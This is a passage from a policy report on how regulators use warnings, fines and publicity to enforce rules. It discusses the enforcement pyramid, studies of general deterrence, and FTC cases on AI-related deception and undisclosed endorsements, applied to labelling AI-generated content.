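*The Fels Effect* (Parker and Nielsen, 2011) used the same survey, which 999 large businesses answered in 2004 and 2005, to compare their opinions of the Australian Competition and Consumer Commission, the national competition and consumer regulator. Firms that saw the regulator as a threat did somewhat more to manage compliance. Firms that saw it as both strong and fair did more still, and had better attitudes to the law. Only a minority held that view, and a firm's resources and management style probably mattered more than its opinion of the regulator. It is also uncertain whether these opinions caused the differences, since a well-run firm with little to hide may find any regulator fair.

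The evidence on harsher treatment for repeat offenders is better. Blundell and colleagues estimated that it greatly reduces the damage from US air pollution. They also found that being a "high priority violator" was a burden on most plants, beyond the fines. *The Clean Air Act Watch List* (2016) studied another list of troublesome plants, which the Environmental Protection Agency had designed for internal use. After a plant first appeared on the list, its chance of violating the rules fell by 10 to 15 percentage points. So an agency may be able to reduce violations by watching a plant more closely, without fining it.

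These plants have chimneys and fixed addresses, and inspectors can return to them for decades. The studies also concern the upper half of the pyramid, so they provide little evidence about whether an advisory letter would have worked just as well at the start.

### Where the pyramid breaks down

Tit for tat works only if a firm is likely enough to meet the agency again. With Scholz's costs, a firm that values next year's dollar at 80 cents will comply only if that chance exceeds 62.5%, because *w* must exceed 0.5 and 0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5. A seller who plans to use an account for a month and then abandon it might put the chance at 5%. That gives a *w* of 0.04, so the seller will cheat. Slow detection has a similar effect. If the agency needs four years to learn whether a firm complied, *w* is at most 0.8⁴, or about 0.41, so even a firm that is certain to meet the agency again does better by evading.

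Scholz blamed infrequent contact for some of the hostility between American firms and the federal workplace safety agency, which had one inspector for every 1,515 sites. California had one milk and dairy inspector for every 63 sites, and those inspectors had a reputation for cooperation.

Ayres and Braithwaite concede that a firm interested only in profit will cheat in a single encounter. But they argue that punishing everyone costs too much, so for minor offences the state may still do better by asking for compliance, since some people will comply because it is the law. Asking is reasonable for a café owner who didn't know that a picture needed a label, but it doesn't work against a seller of fake cures. The agency can better reach that seller through a platform or payment company, where the law allows.

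An agency may also lack some of the steps. The FTC normally can't fine an advertiser for a first deception. Agencies with weak powers sometimes bluff. The sociologist Keith Hawkins found that British water pollution inspectors talked about the humiliation of a prosecution because the fines courts imposed were tiny. A bluff works until a determined firm tests it or the agency reveals its weakness. In 1987 the chairman of the Australian Broadcasting Tribunal called his own agency "a toothless tiger", and newspapers reported the remark.

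A regulator can ask the legislature for a power it lacks, but this can take years. Braithwaite's later work on poor countries, where the state struggles to act forcefully against powerful corporations, suggests that a regulator can escalate more quickly through a network, bringing in other organisations when it can't go further alone. A small agency might ask a regulator with stronger powers, or a payment company, to take the next step.

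Some firms exploit a gentle approach. Many US safety inspectors told researchers that a firm had fooled them at least once, using the relaxed inspections it had earned through past cooperation to hide violations. Deadlines help, and so does finding out why a firm broke the rule. *Really responsive regulation* (Baldwin and Black, 2008) lists the pyramid alongside another approach, in which the regulator responds to an organisation's reasons for not complying. If the agency had bought a Brindle subscription before writing its first letter, it would have known that Brindle's violation came from its business model rather than from a software fault like Larch's, and could have started with the public warning.

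Tough enforcement can also fail. Parker (2006), in *The "Compliance" Trap*, studied Australia's campaign against cartels. A regulator can strengthen a penalty by treating the offence as morally wrong, but this backfires if the public and politicians disagree. Businesses then feel unfairly stigmatised, which makes them less likely to comply in the long run, and large ones lobby to weaken the regulator. She argues that most regulators will avoid this conflict by enforcing the law leniently.

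Output rules differ in how much public support their penalties are likely to have. Few people will defend a website that refuses to remove a fake nude, but many might side with a furniture seller fined heavily for not labelling an AI-generated passer-by in an image. Until a rule has more support, an agency can keep its largest penalties for cases where the harm is obvious.

When violators are many and small, the main obstacle to escalation is the lack of repeated contact, which leaves firms no reason to value the agency's goodwill. Staff time is also limited. If 200,000 small publishers left out a required label, sending each a private notice at two hours apiece would take 400,000 hours, or about 220 people working for a year. Most of these publishers would therefore receive only general guidance, and many would conclude that the agency will take no further action. Fines are also hard to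 collect from them. Political resistance matters less, because small violators have no lobbyists. Large providers and platforms do, but an agency can deal with them often enough to use the whole pyramid.

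## Using warnings and publicity to deter others

An agency that can't write to 200,000 small publishers has to hope that they hear about its action against others. The effect of a case on firms that had no part in it is called general deterrence.

A firm that reads about a competitor's fine may change its conduct for any of three reasons. It may now think the agency is more likely to catch it too. It may learn what the rule means, for example that an invented customer needs a label. Or it may fear seeing its own name in the newspaper, whatever the fine. The right tactics depend on which reason matters most. If firms were only confused about the rule, good guidance would work as well as an enforcement case and cost far less.

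Evidence can partly distinguish these explanations. If a case works by clarifying the rule, other firms should fix only the kind of violation it concerned. If it makes firms think the agency will catch them, they should improve on everything the agency checks, and firms that have recently dealt with the agency should learn less from the case. If it makes firms fear for their reputations, they should react most where customers, workers or neighbours can punish them for a bad one.

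### Press releases about unsafe workplaces

In 2009 the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) told its regional offices to issue a press release whenever an inspection led to penalties of at least $40,000, or $45,000 in some regions. The releases went to local newspapers and trade publications. OSHA didn't announce the threshold, which only about 1% of inspections reached.

Matthew Johnson's *Regulation by Shaming* (2020) used the threshold as a natural experiment. A workplace with a $41,000 penalty is probably no more dangerous than one with a $39,000 penalty, but it was more likely to appear in the local paper. Johnson compared what inspectors later found at other workplaces in the same sector within 5 km of each.

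Regional offices often ignored the threshold, so crossing it raised the chance of a press release by only 24 percentage points. Crossing it also reduced violations at the neighbouring workplaces by 0.40 per inspection. Dividing 0.40 by 0.24 gives the effect of the release itself, about 1.7 fewer violations per inspection, a 73% drop from an average of 2.3.

The effect was weaker within 50 km, at about 30%, but that area contains many more workplaces. Johnson estimated that OSHA would need 210 additional inspections to achieve what one press release did. The true figure could be very different, because the 95% confidence interval for the 73% drop runs from about 19% to 100%. But even a tenth of the estimated effect would equal that of 21 inspections.

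Johnson's results suggest that press releases deter violations mainly by threatening employers' reputations. Within 10 km, a release prevented about 1.8 violations per inspection where unions were strong and had no measurable effect where unions were weak. Workers with bargaining power can use bad publicity to demand safer conditions or higher pay. If employers had worried only about inspectors, the strength of local unions should have mattered much less.

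Johnson also checked whether firms were learning which rules OSHA cared about. Violations of the standards named in the original case fell by 0.22 per inspection, and violations of all other standards fell by the same amount, which he takes as evidence against learning. However, the named violations were less common to begin with, so they fell by 25% while the others fell by 15%. Some firms may therefore have learned about the rules as well as worried about their reputations.

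### Fines at paper mills

In a study of water pollution, the regulator's reputation seems to have mattered more than the firm's. Shimshack and Ward (2005), in *Regulator Reputation, Enforcement, and Environmental Compliance*, followed 217 large US pulp and paper mills, which had to report their own discharges every month. Between 1988 and 1996, regulators imposed only 24 fines for the two pollutants studied, averaging $48,000.

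After a mill was fined, the chance of a violation across the state fell by about 64% the next year and by 27% the year after. The other mills improved almost as much as the fined mill. The researchers concluded that each fine persuaded every mill in the state that the regulator was willing to punish.

Regulators also took 44 formal actions without a fine, such as notices of noncompliance and administrative orders. These had no detectable effect, though a small effect could have gone unnoticed with so few actions. Whether regulators imposed a fine mattered more than its size, since a 10% larger fine reduced violations by only about another 1%.

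These fines were not random, so the evidence is weaker than Johnson's. But a simple comparison gives a similar result, with a violation rate 62% lower in years with a recent fine than in years without one. The two studies are compatible because every workplace near OSHA's threshold had a large penalty, whether or not OSHA publicised it, so Johnson measured what publicity adds to a penalty. Neither study suggests that an agency can rely on warning letters alone.

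### What firms remember

General deterrence requires other firms to hear about the case. Thornton, Gunningham and Kagan (2005), in *General Deterrence and Corporate Environmental Behavior*, chose eight serious pollution cases that the US Environmental Protection Agency had publicised in 2000. Their team telephoned 233 firms in the same industries and states and spoke to the person responsible for environmental compliance at each one.

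Only 42% of the firms recognised the case from their own industry, even after hearing a description of it. But 89% could recall some fine against another company, and 63% said that hearing about such penalties had at some point led them to act. Most of these firms had reviewed their existing programmes. About a third of all the firms had bought new equipment.

The firms weren't calculating their risk carefully. Most of those that guessed the fine in the described case put it at about a tenth of the true amount or less. Firms that knew of more penalties didn't generally think detection was more likely, and firms that thought detection was more likely weren't more likely to have acted.

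Thornton and her colleagues suggest that a penalty often reminds firms to check that their existing procedures still work. It can also reassure a firm that spends money on compliance that its competitors aren't getting away with cheating. An advertiser that pays staff to label every synthetic actor presumably wants to know that its rivals have to do so too.

These are firms' own accounts of what they did, and some may have exaggerated. In the interviews, 97% of the people who could describe a particular case remembered what the company had done, and 83% remembered the penalty. The headline of a press release should therefore name the conduct, such as inventing a doctor to sell knee braces, as well as the fine.

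### Choosing a signal

An agency can send several kinds of signal, and the more believable ones usually cost more. The staff hours below are illustrative.

| Signal | Staff hours | Who is likely to hear | What makes it believable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guidance | 100 in total | Firms already looking for advice, and their lawyers | Specific examples, and later cases that match them |
| Private letter | 2 per letter | The recipient | Copies of the recipient's own unlabelled outputs, and a short deadline |
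| Public letter | 10 per letter | Competitors and customers, if the press reports it | A second check, with the result published |
| Grouped announcement | 40, plus the cases | National press, trade bodies and law firms | Complaints already filed in court |
| First large fine | 2,000 if the firm fights it | Most of the industry | The firm has to pay |

Guidance is the best choice when firms want to comply but don't know how. It does little to deter a firm that already understands the rule. Private letters suit violations that the agency can document with little effort. They deter nobody else unless recipients talk, so an agency that sends 50 letters should at least publish the number and a sample with the names removed. Public letters, such as those the FTC sent to influencers in 2017, also put the agency's credibility at risk, because outsiders can see whether the recipients changed anything.

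A modest fine within six months, with good publicity, is probably a better first case than a record fine that takes three years. Large fines are easier to remember. Of the people in the telephone survey who could put a figure on a fine they recalled, 43% described one of at least $1 million. But an agency sends no signal while it waits for a record fine, and the paper mills responded to much smaller ones.

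### Operation AI Comply

On 25 September 2024, the FTC announced five cases together as Operation AI Comply. Its chair at the time, Lina Khan, said there was "no AI exemption from the laws on the books". Grouping the cases took the agency little extra work. It had already filed the one against FBA Machine in June, and in a later summary it also counted an older case, Automators, as part of the sweep.

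Most of these cases would have looked like ordinary frauds if the FTC had announced them separately, but announcing them together drew the attention of businesses unconnected to online shops. Two days after the announcement, Arnold & Porter advised companies in *FTC Unveils Expanded Crackdown on AI Abuses* (2024) to be ready for the operation. Law firms pass on this kind of news for free, though mostly to businesses that can afford lawyers.

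| Company | What the FTC alleged | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| DoNotPay | Its "robot lawyer" couldn't replace a human one | Final order in January 2025; $193,000 and a notice to subscribers |
| Ecommerce Empire Builders | False promises of income from AI-powered online shops | Order agreed in May 2025; ban on selling business opportunities; assets handed over for refunds |
| Ascend Ecom | Similar promises that cost customers at least $25 million | Court order in August 2025; permanent ban |
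| FBA Machine | Similar promises that cost customers more than $15.9 million | Settlement in 2025; permanent ban |
| Rytr | Its tool generated false customer reviews | Settlement order, which the FTC set aside in December 2025 |

By 2026, orders from four of the five cases were still in force. All five cases ended in settlements, so no court ruled on how the law applies to AI. Collecting money was harder than obtaining the bans. Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz's *FTC Shuts Down AI-Driven Business Opportunity Scheme* (2025) describes the ban on FBA Machine, and the FTC said the full judgment would become due immediately if the defendants had lied about their finances.

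The agency kept bringing similar cases after its leadership changed. The FTC says it sued Click Profit, another seller of online shops, in March 2025 and later secured permanent bans. MyChesCo's *FTC Settlement Bars Firm Over Alleged Business Scam Claims* reports a similar ban for Air AI. The lawyer Laura Kim saw the Workado case and a $17 million settlement with Cleo AI, a cash-advance app, as signs that the new leadership would apply ordinary deception law to AI.

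The FTC's sweep sent a less clear signal about rules on AI outputs. Only the Rytr case concerned what an AI system produced, and the FTC later abandoned it. The other four concerned exaggerated claims about products and business schemes. A publisher of unlabelled AI videos could reasonably have concluded that the announcement didn't apply to them.

The later cases don't show whether the sweep deterred anyone, only that the FTC was still looking and could still find sellers to sue. A better test would have been to take random samples of advertisements for AI business schemes before the announcement and six months after it, and compare the share making unsupported promises.

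### How a threat wears out

In one pollution case from the telephone survey, a metal-plating company in Denver received 56 warnings in ten years and kept discharging metals into the city's sewers. By the 20th warning, say, it had good reason to expect that ignoring the next one would only bring another. The case ended with a $250,000 fine for the company and a 12-month jail sentence for a vice-president.

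Other firms learn from unpunished violations too. Suppose a publisher thinks there is a 50% chance that the agency is serious. A serious agency would fine 30% of those who ignore its letters, and a bluffing one would fine nobody. The publisher gains 10 by violating and would pay 100 if fined, so it complies only if the risk of a fine exceeds 10%. These numbers are invented, but ordinary probability determines how the publisher's belief changes as it sees violations go unpunished.

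| Firms known to have ignored a letter without a fine | Chance that the agency is serious | Risk of a fine |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 15% |
| 1 | 41% | 12% |
| 2 | 33% | 9.9% |
| 5 | 14% | 4.3% |
| 10 | 3% | 0.8% |

Seeing two firms go unpunished is enough to make violating worthwhile for the publisher. A single fine would deter the publisher, because a bluffing agency would never impose one. The publisher would then know the agency was serious and put the risk at 30%.

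Real firms don't update their beliefs this neatly, but the paper mills' response to a fine also faded, falling by more than half in the second year. The effect of OSHA's press releases showed no clear decline over three years, possibly because OSHA kept issuing new ones.

### Planning the follow-up before the first letter

An agency should decide how many letters to send by working backwards from the cases it can afford to bring. If *H* is the number of staff hours available, *a* the hours needed to write and recheck each letter, *q* the share of recipients who will ignore it and *c* the hours per case, the largest number of letters it can fully back up is

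*H* / (*a* + *q* × *c*)

Suppose an agency has 3,000 hours to send warning letters and bring a case against every recipient who ignores one. Each letter takes three hours, including the recheck, and each case takes 300. If a quarter of recipients ignore the letter, the agency can send 38. If 40% ignore it, the agency can send only 24. An agency that has never sent such letters doesn't know what share of recipients will ignore them, so it should start with 24 and send more if the response is good.

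If it sent 500 letters instead, writing and rechecking them would use half of its hours. If a quarter of recipients ignored the letters, it would have 125 holdouts but only enough time left for five cases. The other 120 would learn that ignoring a letter has no consequences, and so would anyone they told.

The rest of the plan should also be ready before the letters go out.

1. Measure compliance in a random sample, including firms that won't receive a letter.
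2. Save the evidence against every recipient, and draft a complaint against at least one likely holdout.
3. Reserve staff for the recheck on the day after the deadline.
4. Decide who can approve a case, and get that person's agreement to the timetable.
5. Set a date for publishing the results, however they turn out.
6. Repeat the random sample six months later.

Publishing the results matters most when the warning letters work. If all 24 recipients fix their labels, the agency brings no cases, and to outsiders it appears to have done nothing. It should announce that it rechecked the 24 firms and that all of them now comply.

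The agency can also use the letters to find out why firms respond. It could randomly choose which firms get a letter that explains the rule, which get one that describes recent fines, and which get one warning that the agency will publish the names of firms that don't comply. After several rounds, it would know which version worked best on the publishers it regulates and would depend less on evidence from paper mills.

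### Publishers who never hear the news

The mills and workplaces in these studies had fixed addresses and belonged to recognised industries, so their managers could read about a neighbour in the local paper or a trade magazine. An earlier version of Johnson's study, Johnson (2017), found that press releases had no effect on workplaces in other sectors, even those nearby. A fine for a knee brace seller may therefore deter other knee brace sellers but not furniture sellers who use the same image generator.

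Many publishers of AI outputs have no trade press. Someone who runs 30 video accounts from home is unlikely to read FTC announcements. An agency could ask advertising platforms to show a notice to everyone who uploads a health advertisement, or ask app stores to email the developers of image apps. These messages would reach people while they were making the relevant decision, but the agency would need the platforms' cooperation.

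Reputation also matters less to a firm that can change its name. Ascend had operated under at least eight names, according to the FTC. The man behind FBA Machine had called the business Passive Scaling until 2023, when he renamed it after customers demanded refunds and sued. In such cases the agency should name the people in charge, as the FTC did, and seek orders that bind them personally.

Bad publicity does little harm to a publisher whose audience doesn't care about the violation, even if the publisher has a valuable name. OSHA's press releases worked where workers could use the information against their employers. Patients might stop buying from a company that used AI to invent a surgeon, but few people would boycott a furniture shop over an AI-generated passer-by. The figure of 210 inspections is therefore a poor guide to what a press release about a missing label would achieve. The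 evidence applies best to providers of well-known AI products, which follow news about regulators and have business customers who may ask questions.

### Naming a firm before any finding

Publicity can punish a firm before anyone has established that it broke the law. In *Strategic Public Shaming*, Zhang found that firms' share prices fell significantly when a Chinese antitrust agency disclosed that it was investigating them. How the agency disclosed an investigation depended on whether the firm was cooperating. An official with that power can press an innocent firm to give in, because fighting the case brings more bad publicity.

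Operation AI Comply shows that this can happen under a more cautious procedure. The FTC described its claims as allegations, and DoNotPay settled without admitting or denying them, as ABA Journal's *'Robot lawyer' website DoNotPay settles FTC claims it couldn't deliver on promises* reports. Ascend's operators also admitted no liability, according to Midpage's *Federal Trade Commission v. Ascend Capventures Inc* (2025). Many readers will still remember these companies as guilty. Rytr spent 15 months under that suspicion before the FTC decided that its complaint hadn't shown a violation.

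The main argument for naming firms early is that customers may need protection before a judgment. If a company is selling fake cures with invented doctors, waiting a year could harm people's health. That argument doesn't apply to most missing labels. It is also about protecting buyers rather than deterring other firms, and the evidence on deterrence gives little support for early naming because it comes from publicity later in the process. OSHA issued its releases after inspectors had visited and set a penalty, and the pollution cases in the telephone survey were final enforcement actions.

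An agency can often get much of the benefit of publicity without naming firms. For example, it could publish a notice that it found 40 unlabelled advertisements with invented doctors, and include two anonymised examples. This would clarify the rule and show other advertisers that the agency is checking. The agency would lose only the threat to firms' reputations, which it can restore by promising to name any firm that hasn't complied by the deadline.

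If the agency does name a firm before a finding, it should first show the firm the evidence and allow a few days for a reply, unless the delay would endanger people. It should never name a firm because of a detector's flag alone. If a case collapses, the agency should send a correction to every outlet that received the original announcement and add it to the top of the announcement's web page, where potential customers are likely to look.

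## What the FTC's endorsement-disclosure campaigns did and achieved

For more than 15 years the FTC has tried to get people who post paid endorsements on social media to disclose that the seller paid for them. There are too many of these people to sue. The effort is the closest precedent for a labelling rule on AI content, because in both cases most of the publishers are small, the violation is a missing notice, and a viewer usually can't tell that one is missing.

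### The duty to disclose a connection

The FTC requires endorsers to clearly disclose any material connection to the company whose product they endorse, unless the context already makes it obvious. A material connection is one that might affect how much weight consumers give the endorsement. For example, a runner who posts a photograph of herself in a knee brace and writes that it saved her season has a material connection if the brace maker paid her, gave her the brace or employs her husband. The brace maker shares responsibility for the disclosure.

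The FTC explains this duty in its Endorsement Guides, which date from 1980. It revised them in 2009 to cover bloggers and other people who recommend products online. A second revision, in 2023, extended the definition of an endorsement to fake reviews, virtual influencers and social media tags, according to Everything-PR's *FTC Influencer Disclosure Rules 2026 Complete Guide*. In that revision, the FTC also defined "clear and conspicuous" and reminded advertisers that they are responsible for the endorsements they use.

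Arnold & Porter's *Influencer Marketing Under the Microscope* (2025) points out that the Guides also apply to computer-made endorsers. If an AI system created the runner, the brace maker must still disclose its connection to the post. The Guides don't separately require a notice that she is artificial, but her story about the season would be false because she has never run.

The Guides explain to companies how the FTC interprets the general ban on deception. They aren't law themselves, so in each case the agency still has to prove that a hidden connection was likely to mislead people about something that mattered to them.

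### From brands to influencers and back

The FTC first pursued the companies that paid for endorsements. In 2015 it charged AmeriFreight, a car-shipping broker, with boasting about its high ratings while hiding the discounts it gave customers for posting reviews, according to Revision Legal's *FTC Clamps Down on False and Misleading Customer Reviews*.

The next year, a single case against the retailer Lord & Taylor covered posts by 50 fashion influencers, which shows why brands made good targets. The company had paid them between $1,000 and $4,000 each to post pictures of themselves in the same dress on one weekend. Its contracts told them which account and hashtag to mention, and it approved the posts in advance, but it didn't require them to disclose the payment. The posts reached 11.4 million Instagram users, and the dress sold out. The settlement required Lord & Taylor to monitor its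 influencers in future but didn't include a fine.

In April 2017 the FTC announced that its staff had sent more than 90 letters to influencers and marketers, following petitions from the advocacy group Public Citizen and its allies. It was the first time staff had written to influencers directly. Much of the advice was about layout. Phones showed only the first three lines of a long Instagram caption, so the disclosure had to come before the "more" button. Staff also warned that many readers wouldn't understand "#sp", "#partner" or a thank-you to the brand. They hadn't first established that every post was paid, which made the letters less work to prepare, but some recipients may have had nothing to disclose.

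That September the agency wrote again to 21 of the influencers, this time asking about their connections to particular companies. It also announced its first settlement with individual influencers, two YouTube personalities who had promoted a lottery for video game items without disclosing that they owned it, according to ZwillGen's *Individual Influencers Settle with the FTC over Undisclosed Endorsements* (2017). They paid no fine either. The case was easier to prove than most, because company records show who owns a business, while there may be no public record of a free handbag. But it was a poor signal to the people who had received letters, because few of them secretly owned the brands they promoted.

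The FTC then published a short brochure, *Disclosures 101 for Social Media Influencers* (2019), and went back to suing a brand. Teami sold teas that it said would help people lose weight and treat serious illnesses, and it advertised them through celebrities such as Cardi B. The FTC had warned the company about disclosures in 2018. The settlement in March 2020 set a judgment of $15.2 million but suspended most of it once Teami had paid $1 million, because the company couldn't afford more. The FTC also sent warning letters to ten of the influencers. The false health claims were a large part of the case, so the $1 million isn't a good guide to what a company would pay for undisclosed endorsements alone.

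### Why the FTC relied on letters

The FTC usually can't fine anyone for a first deception. It can get an order that forbids the conduct, typically for 20 years, and seek fines if the party breaks it. An influencer who received one of the 2017 letters therefore risked legal costs, some embarrassment and an order not to repeat the conduct.

For decades the agency had partly made up for this by asking federal courts to order refunds. In April 2021 the Supreme Court ended that practice in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC*. The case concerned payday lending businesses controlled by Scott Tucker, and a lower court had ordered $1.27 billion in repayments. The justices held unanimously that the provision the FTC had relied on lets courts grant injunctions but not order refunds. The agency had used the same provision to sue Teami.

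*AMG* left the FTC with slower or narrower routes to money, unless a company agrees to pay in a settlement.

| What the company did | Can the FTC get a fine? | Can it get refunds from a court? |
|---|---|---|
| Deceived people for the first time, for example by hiding a payment | No | Only after winning an administrative case, and then proving that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent |
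| Broke an earlier order against it | Yes | Yes |
| Did something that it knew the FTC had found unlawful in a contested case | Yes | Only by the same slow route as for a first deception |
| Broke a specific FTC rule that it knew or should have known about | Yes | Yes |

The FTC has since tried to move hidden endorsements and fake reviews out of the top row.

### Notices of penalty offenses

In October 2021 the FTC sent more than 700 companies a notice of penalty offenses on endorsements, which lists conduct the agency had already found unlawful in cases against others. Receiving the notice didn't mean a company had done anything wrong. But a company that has read it can't easily claim ignorance, so if it then does something on the list, the FTC can ask a court to fine it. The maximum at the time was $43,792 per violation. BBB National Programs' *Misleading Endorsements and Testimonials May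 Lead to Civil Penalties* took the notices as a sign of the FTC's continued interest in misleading endorsements.

Sending these notices takes very little staff time. If each one took half an hour to prepare and send (an illustrative figure), all 700 would take 350 hours, close to the 300 hours assumed earlier for one modest case. The agency can also use the same text every time.

But the threat is weaker than it looks. The FTC can rely only on findings from cases it litigated to a decision, and the modern influencer cases mostly ended in settlements, so the notice rests on decisions that predate social media. A company could argue that a ruling on printed testimonials doesn't settle what an Instagram caption must contain. A court would also decide the facts for itself and could review the FTC's view of the law.

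This route has led to fines. In 2023 WealthPress, which sold investment advice, agreed to a $500,000 penalty based partly on a similar notice it had received about claims of easy earnings. But the endorsement notices mostly went to large advertisers, retailers and advertising agencies, so a small brace maker probably never saw one.

In November 2023 the FTC used the notice in a more targeted way. It sent the notice with letters to two trade groups, the American Beverage Association and the Canadian Sugar Institute, and to 12 dietitians and other health influencers who had posted about the safety of the sweetener aspartame or the benefits of sugar. The letters identified particular posts, and the agency published them with the recipients' names. By then each violation could bring a fine of up to $50,120. These letters were better than the 2017 letter because recipients could see both the evidence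 and a possible fine. No fine against any of the 14 appears to be public.

### The 2024 rule on reviews and testimonials

A rule gives the FTC firmer ground than old decisions do. The commissioners approved one on reviews and testimonials by five votes to none in August 2024, and it took effect on 21 October. Everything-PR's *FTC Fake Review Rule* (2026) lists six bans:

- fake reviews and testimonials, including AI-generated ones
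- payment for a review on condition that it is positive, or negative
- reviews by managers, employees and other insiders who don't disclose their connection
- review sites that pretend to be independent of the seller that controls them
- the use of threats to suppress bad reviews, or false claims that a page shows all reviews
- trade in fake followers, views and similar signs of popularity

For a knowing violation, the FTC can go to court without an earlier order or notice and ask for up to $53,088.

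The rule still leaves out most of the posts that the FTC wrote to influencers about in 2017. The National Law Review's *Seeing Stars* (2026) explains that the Endorsement Guides expect disclosure from anyone with an unexpected connection to the seller, but the rule's disclosure duty covers only insiders. A testimonial for the knee brace from an AI-made customer breaks the rule because she doesn't exist, and one from the brace maker's sales manager breaks it if he poses as an ordinary buyer. But a runner who was paid, wore the brace and honestly likes it breaks only the general ban on deception if she hides the payment, so the FTC normally can't fine her for a first offence. The rule therefore strengthened the agency's enforcement more against invented endorsers than against the hidden payments it had been pursuing since 2009.

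The FTC was slow to enforce the Consumer Reviews Rule. Its first public step came on 22 December 2025, 14 months after the rule took effect, when it sent warning letters to ten companies without naming them, according to Inside Privacy's *FTC Issues Warning Letters for Violations of Consumer Reviews Rule*. In its *2025 Fake Review Warning Template* (2025), the FTC told recipients to stop any violations and remove problem reviews where necessary, and warned that it might take legal action if it received more reports. Meanwhile, it kept enforcing the general ban on unfair or deceptive practices. DLA Piper (2025) describes a July 2025 case in which the agency for the first time called it unfair to ask only satisfied customers for reviews, or to pay customers to remove honest negative ones.

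Court and administrative cases under the rule followed in 2026. In April the FTC announced a settlement with TruHeight, which sold supplements that supposedly made children taller. The company's website had carried several thousand five-star reviews written by its own employees. Bots also ran fake social media profiles that posted software-generated comments on the company's pages. This is the closest the endorsement campaign has come to an enforcement case about AI output. The agency didn't need a watermark or a detector to bring the case, because it only had to show that the people behind the comments didn't exist.

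The order set a $4 million judgment, of which TruHeight will pay $750,000 because it can't afford the rest. The maximum penalty was $53,088 per fake review, so 100 reviews could have cost it $5.3 million, but that maximum had little effect on the amount a company of this size will pay.

In May the Justice Department, acting for the FTC, and the state of Illinois sued Premium Home Service. The FTC alleges that the company created thousands of listings for home repair firms that didn't exist and filled them with invented praise, partly to dilute one-star reviews from real customers. Inside Privacy's *FTC and DOJ Continue Focus on Consumer Reviews Rule* adds that the company allegedly used pictures of real people to make the reviews look genuine. The complaint seeks fines under the Consumer Reviews Rule and money for consumers. Minnesota sued separately at the same time.

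Reviews were also an issue in cases with other targets. LexBlog reports that the FTC accused Publishing.com of hiding that employees and relatives had written some of its reviews, and of making some refunds conditional on positive testimonials. In October 2026 a federal court temporarily halted the activities of Digital Forensics, which sold help to victims of sexual blackmail. The allegations against it include deceptive reviews, according to Newsroom America.

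The largest sum came on 24 November, when Shein agreed to pay $100 million, which will go to customers as redress. The FTC's allegations concerned shipping times, the origin of cotton and checks on suppliers, as well as reviews (D'Innocenzio, 2026, *Shein to pay $100 million to settle Federal Trade Commission allegations*). Shein admitted no liability, and the order forbids it to suppress negative reviews.

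None of these cases depended on an influencer hiding a payment. Private lawyers have sued over some hidden payments. A proposed class action in New York accuses the clothing company Gymshark of paying an "army" of influencers who didn't disclose the arrangement, according to Law360's *Gymshark's Paid Influencer 'Army' Hides Ad Deals, Says Suit*. Such suits take no FTC staff time, but the lawyers choose defendants who can pay, which again means brands.

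### Did the 2017 letters work?

The 2017 letters are the best-studied part of the campaign, but the studies seem to contradict each other. Two watchdog groups checked whether the recipients complied. *Regulatory Warnings and Endorsement Disclosures on Social Media* (Rishabh and Gangwar, 2023) compared recipients with other influencers before and after the letters.

| | Public Citizen, June 2017 | A second watchdog's complaint to the FTC, March 2019 | Rishabh and Gangwar |
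|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts | 46 influencers who received a letter | The 21 who received a second letter | 61, of which 32 had received a letter |
| Posts | 412 advertisements | More than 1,400 posts that it considered deceptive | About 147,600 posts of all kinds |
| Period | 1 May to 12 June 2017 | May 2017 to December 2018 | 2013 to 2019 |
| Measure | Whether each advertisement met FTC standards | Whether each influencer was still breaking them | Share of all posts tagged as advertisements |
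| Result | 327 advertisements (79%) fell short | 20 of the 21 were still in violation | The share rose from 1.06% to 2.86% among recipients |

Public Citizen's *Investigation Shows That FTC's Reminder Letters Are Ineffective at Disclosing Paid Posts* (2017) reported that only one of the influencers who posted sponsored content complied every time. Some disclosed one advertisement but not another. The group concluded that the letters had failed and asked for enforcement action.

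Both results can be true because they measure different things. Public Citizen measured how many advertisements fell short after the letters and had no comparable figure from before them. If, hypothetically, the recipients had properly disclosed 8% of their advertisements before April 2017, a rise to 21% would have been a large improvement, and Public Citizen would still have found 79% deficient.

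The standards differed too. Rishabh and Gangwar counted a post as disclosed if it carried one of the hashtags on an FTC list. The second watchdog treated "#ad" in the middle of a long caption as a violation, because readers could easily miss it. An influencer who responded to the letter by adding a hashtag there would therefore count as an improvement in one study and a violator in the other. Complying every time is also much harder than complying more often, and an influencer who properly labelled 19 of 20 advertisements would still appear on the watchdog's list.

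Neither watchdog was neutral, since Public Citizen had petitioned the FTC to act and the other group wanted it to sue. But they examined the posts themselves, and the failures they described are easy to recognise. Their figures are good evidence that most recipients kept breaking the rules, though they don't show that the letters had no effect.

The academic study has a comparison group, which should help show what the letters changed. *On Peers and Agent Choice* (Rishabh, 2022), a dissertation containing an earlier version of the study, gives the share of posts tagged as advertisements in three groups.

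| Group | Before the letters | After | Rise in percentage points | Multiple of the earlier share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recipients (32 accounts) | 1.06% | 2.86% | 1.8 | 2.7 |
| US influencers who got no letter (11) | 0.905% | 2.62% | 1.7 | 2.9 |
| Influencers abroad (18) | 0.086% | 0.396% | 0.3 | 4.6 |

Rishabh uses the foreign accounts to estimate what would have happened without the letters. By his estimates, the letters raised the share by about 1.6 percentage points among recipients and 1.5 among the other Americans. He attributes the second increase to general deterrence, since influencers run large businesses, follow industry news and don't want to receive letters themselves.

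That may be right, but the same table also supports a less favorable reading. The recipients improved hardly more than the Americans who got no letter, so either the publicity caused almost all of the improvement or something else was raising the number of tagged posts in the United States. Instagram, for example, introduced its own "paid partnership" notice in 2017, and advertisers were spending more on influencers every year. When each group's later share is measured as a multiple of its earlier share, the foreign accounts improved most. Whether to compare multiples or percentage points depends on whether an account starting at 0.09% would normally gain as many points as one starting at 1%, and the data can't settle that.

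The groups are also small, and their membership is a little odd. Only 1,050 of the 147,600 posts carried an advertising hashtag, an average of about 17 per account over six years, so a few busy accounts could shift the results. The unwarned Americans include Nike's own account, which has no payment to disclose when it promotes Nike. The foreign group includes Katy Perry and Taylor Swift, apparently because the study sorted accounts by where their audiences were. When Rishabh narrowed the data to the months around the letters, the effects on disclosure were no longer statistically significant unless he took logarithms of the figures.

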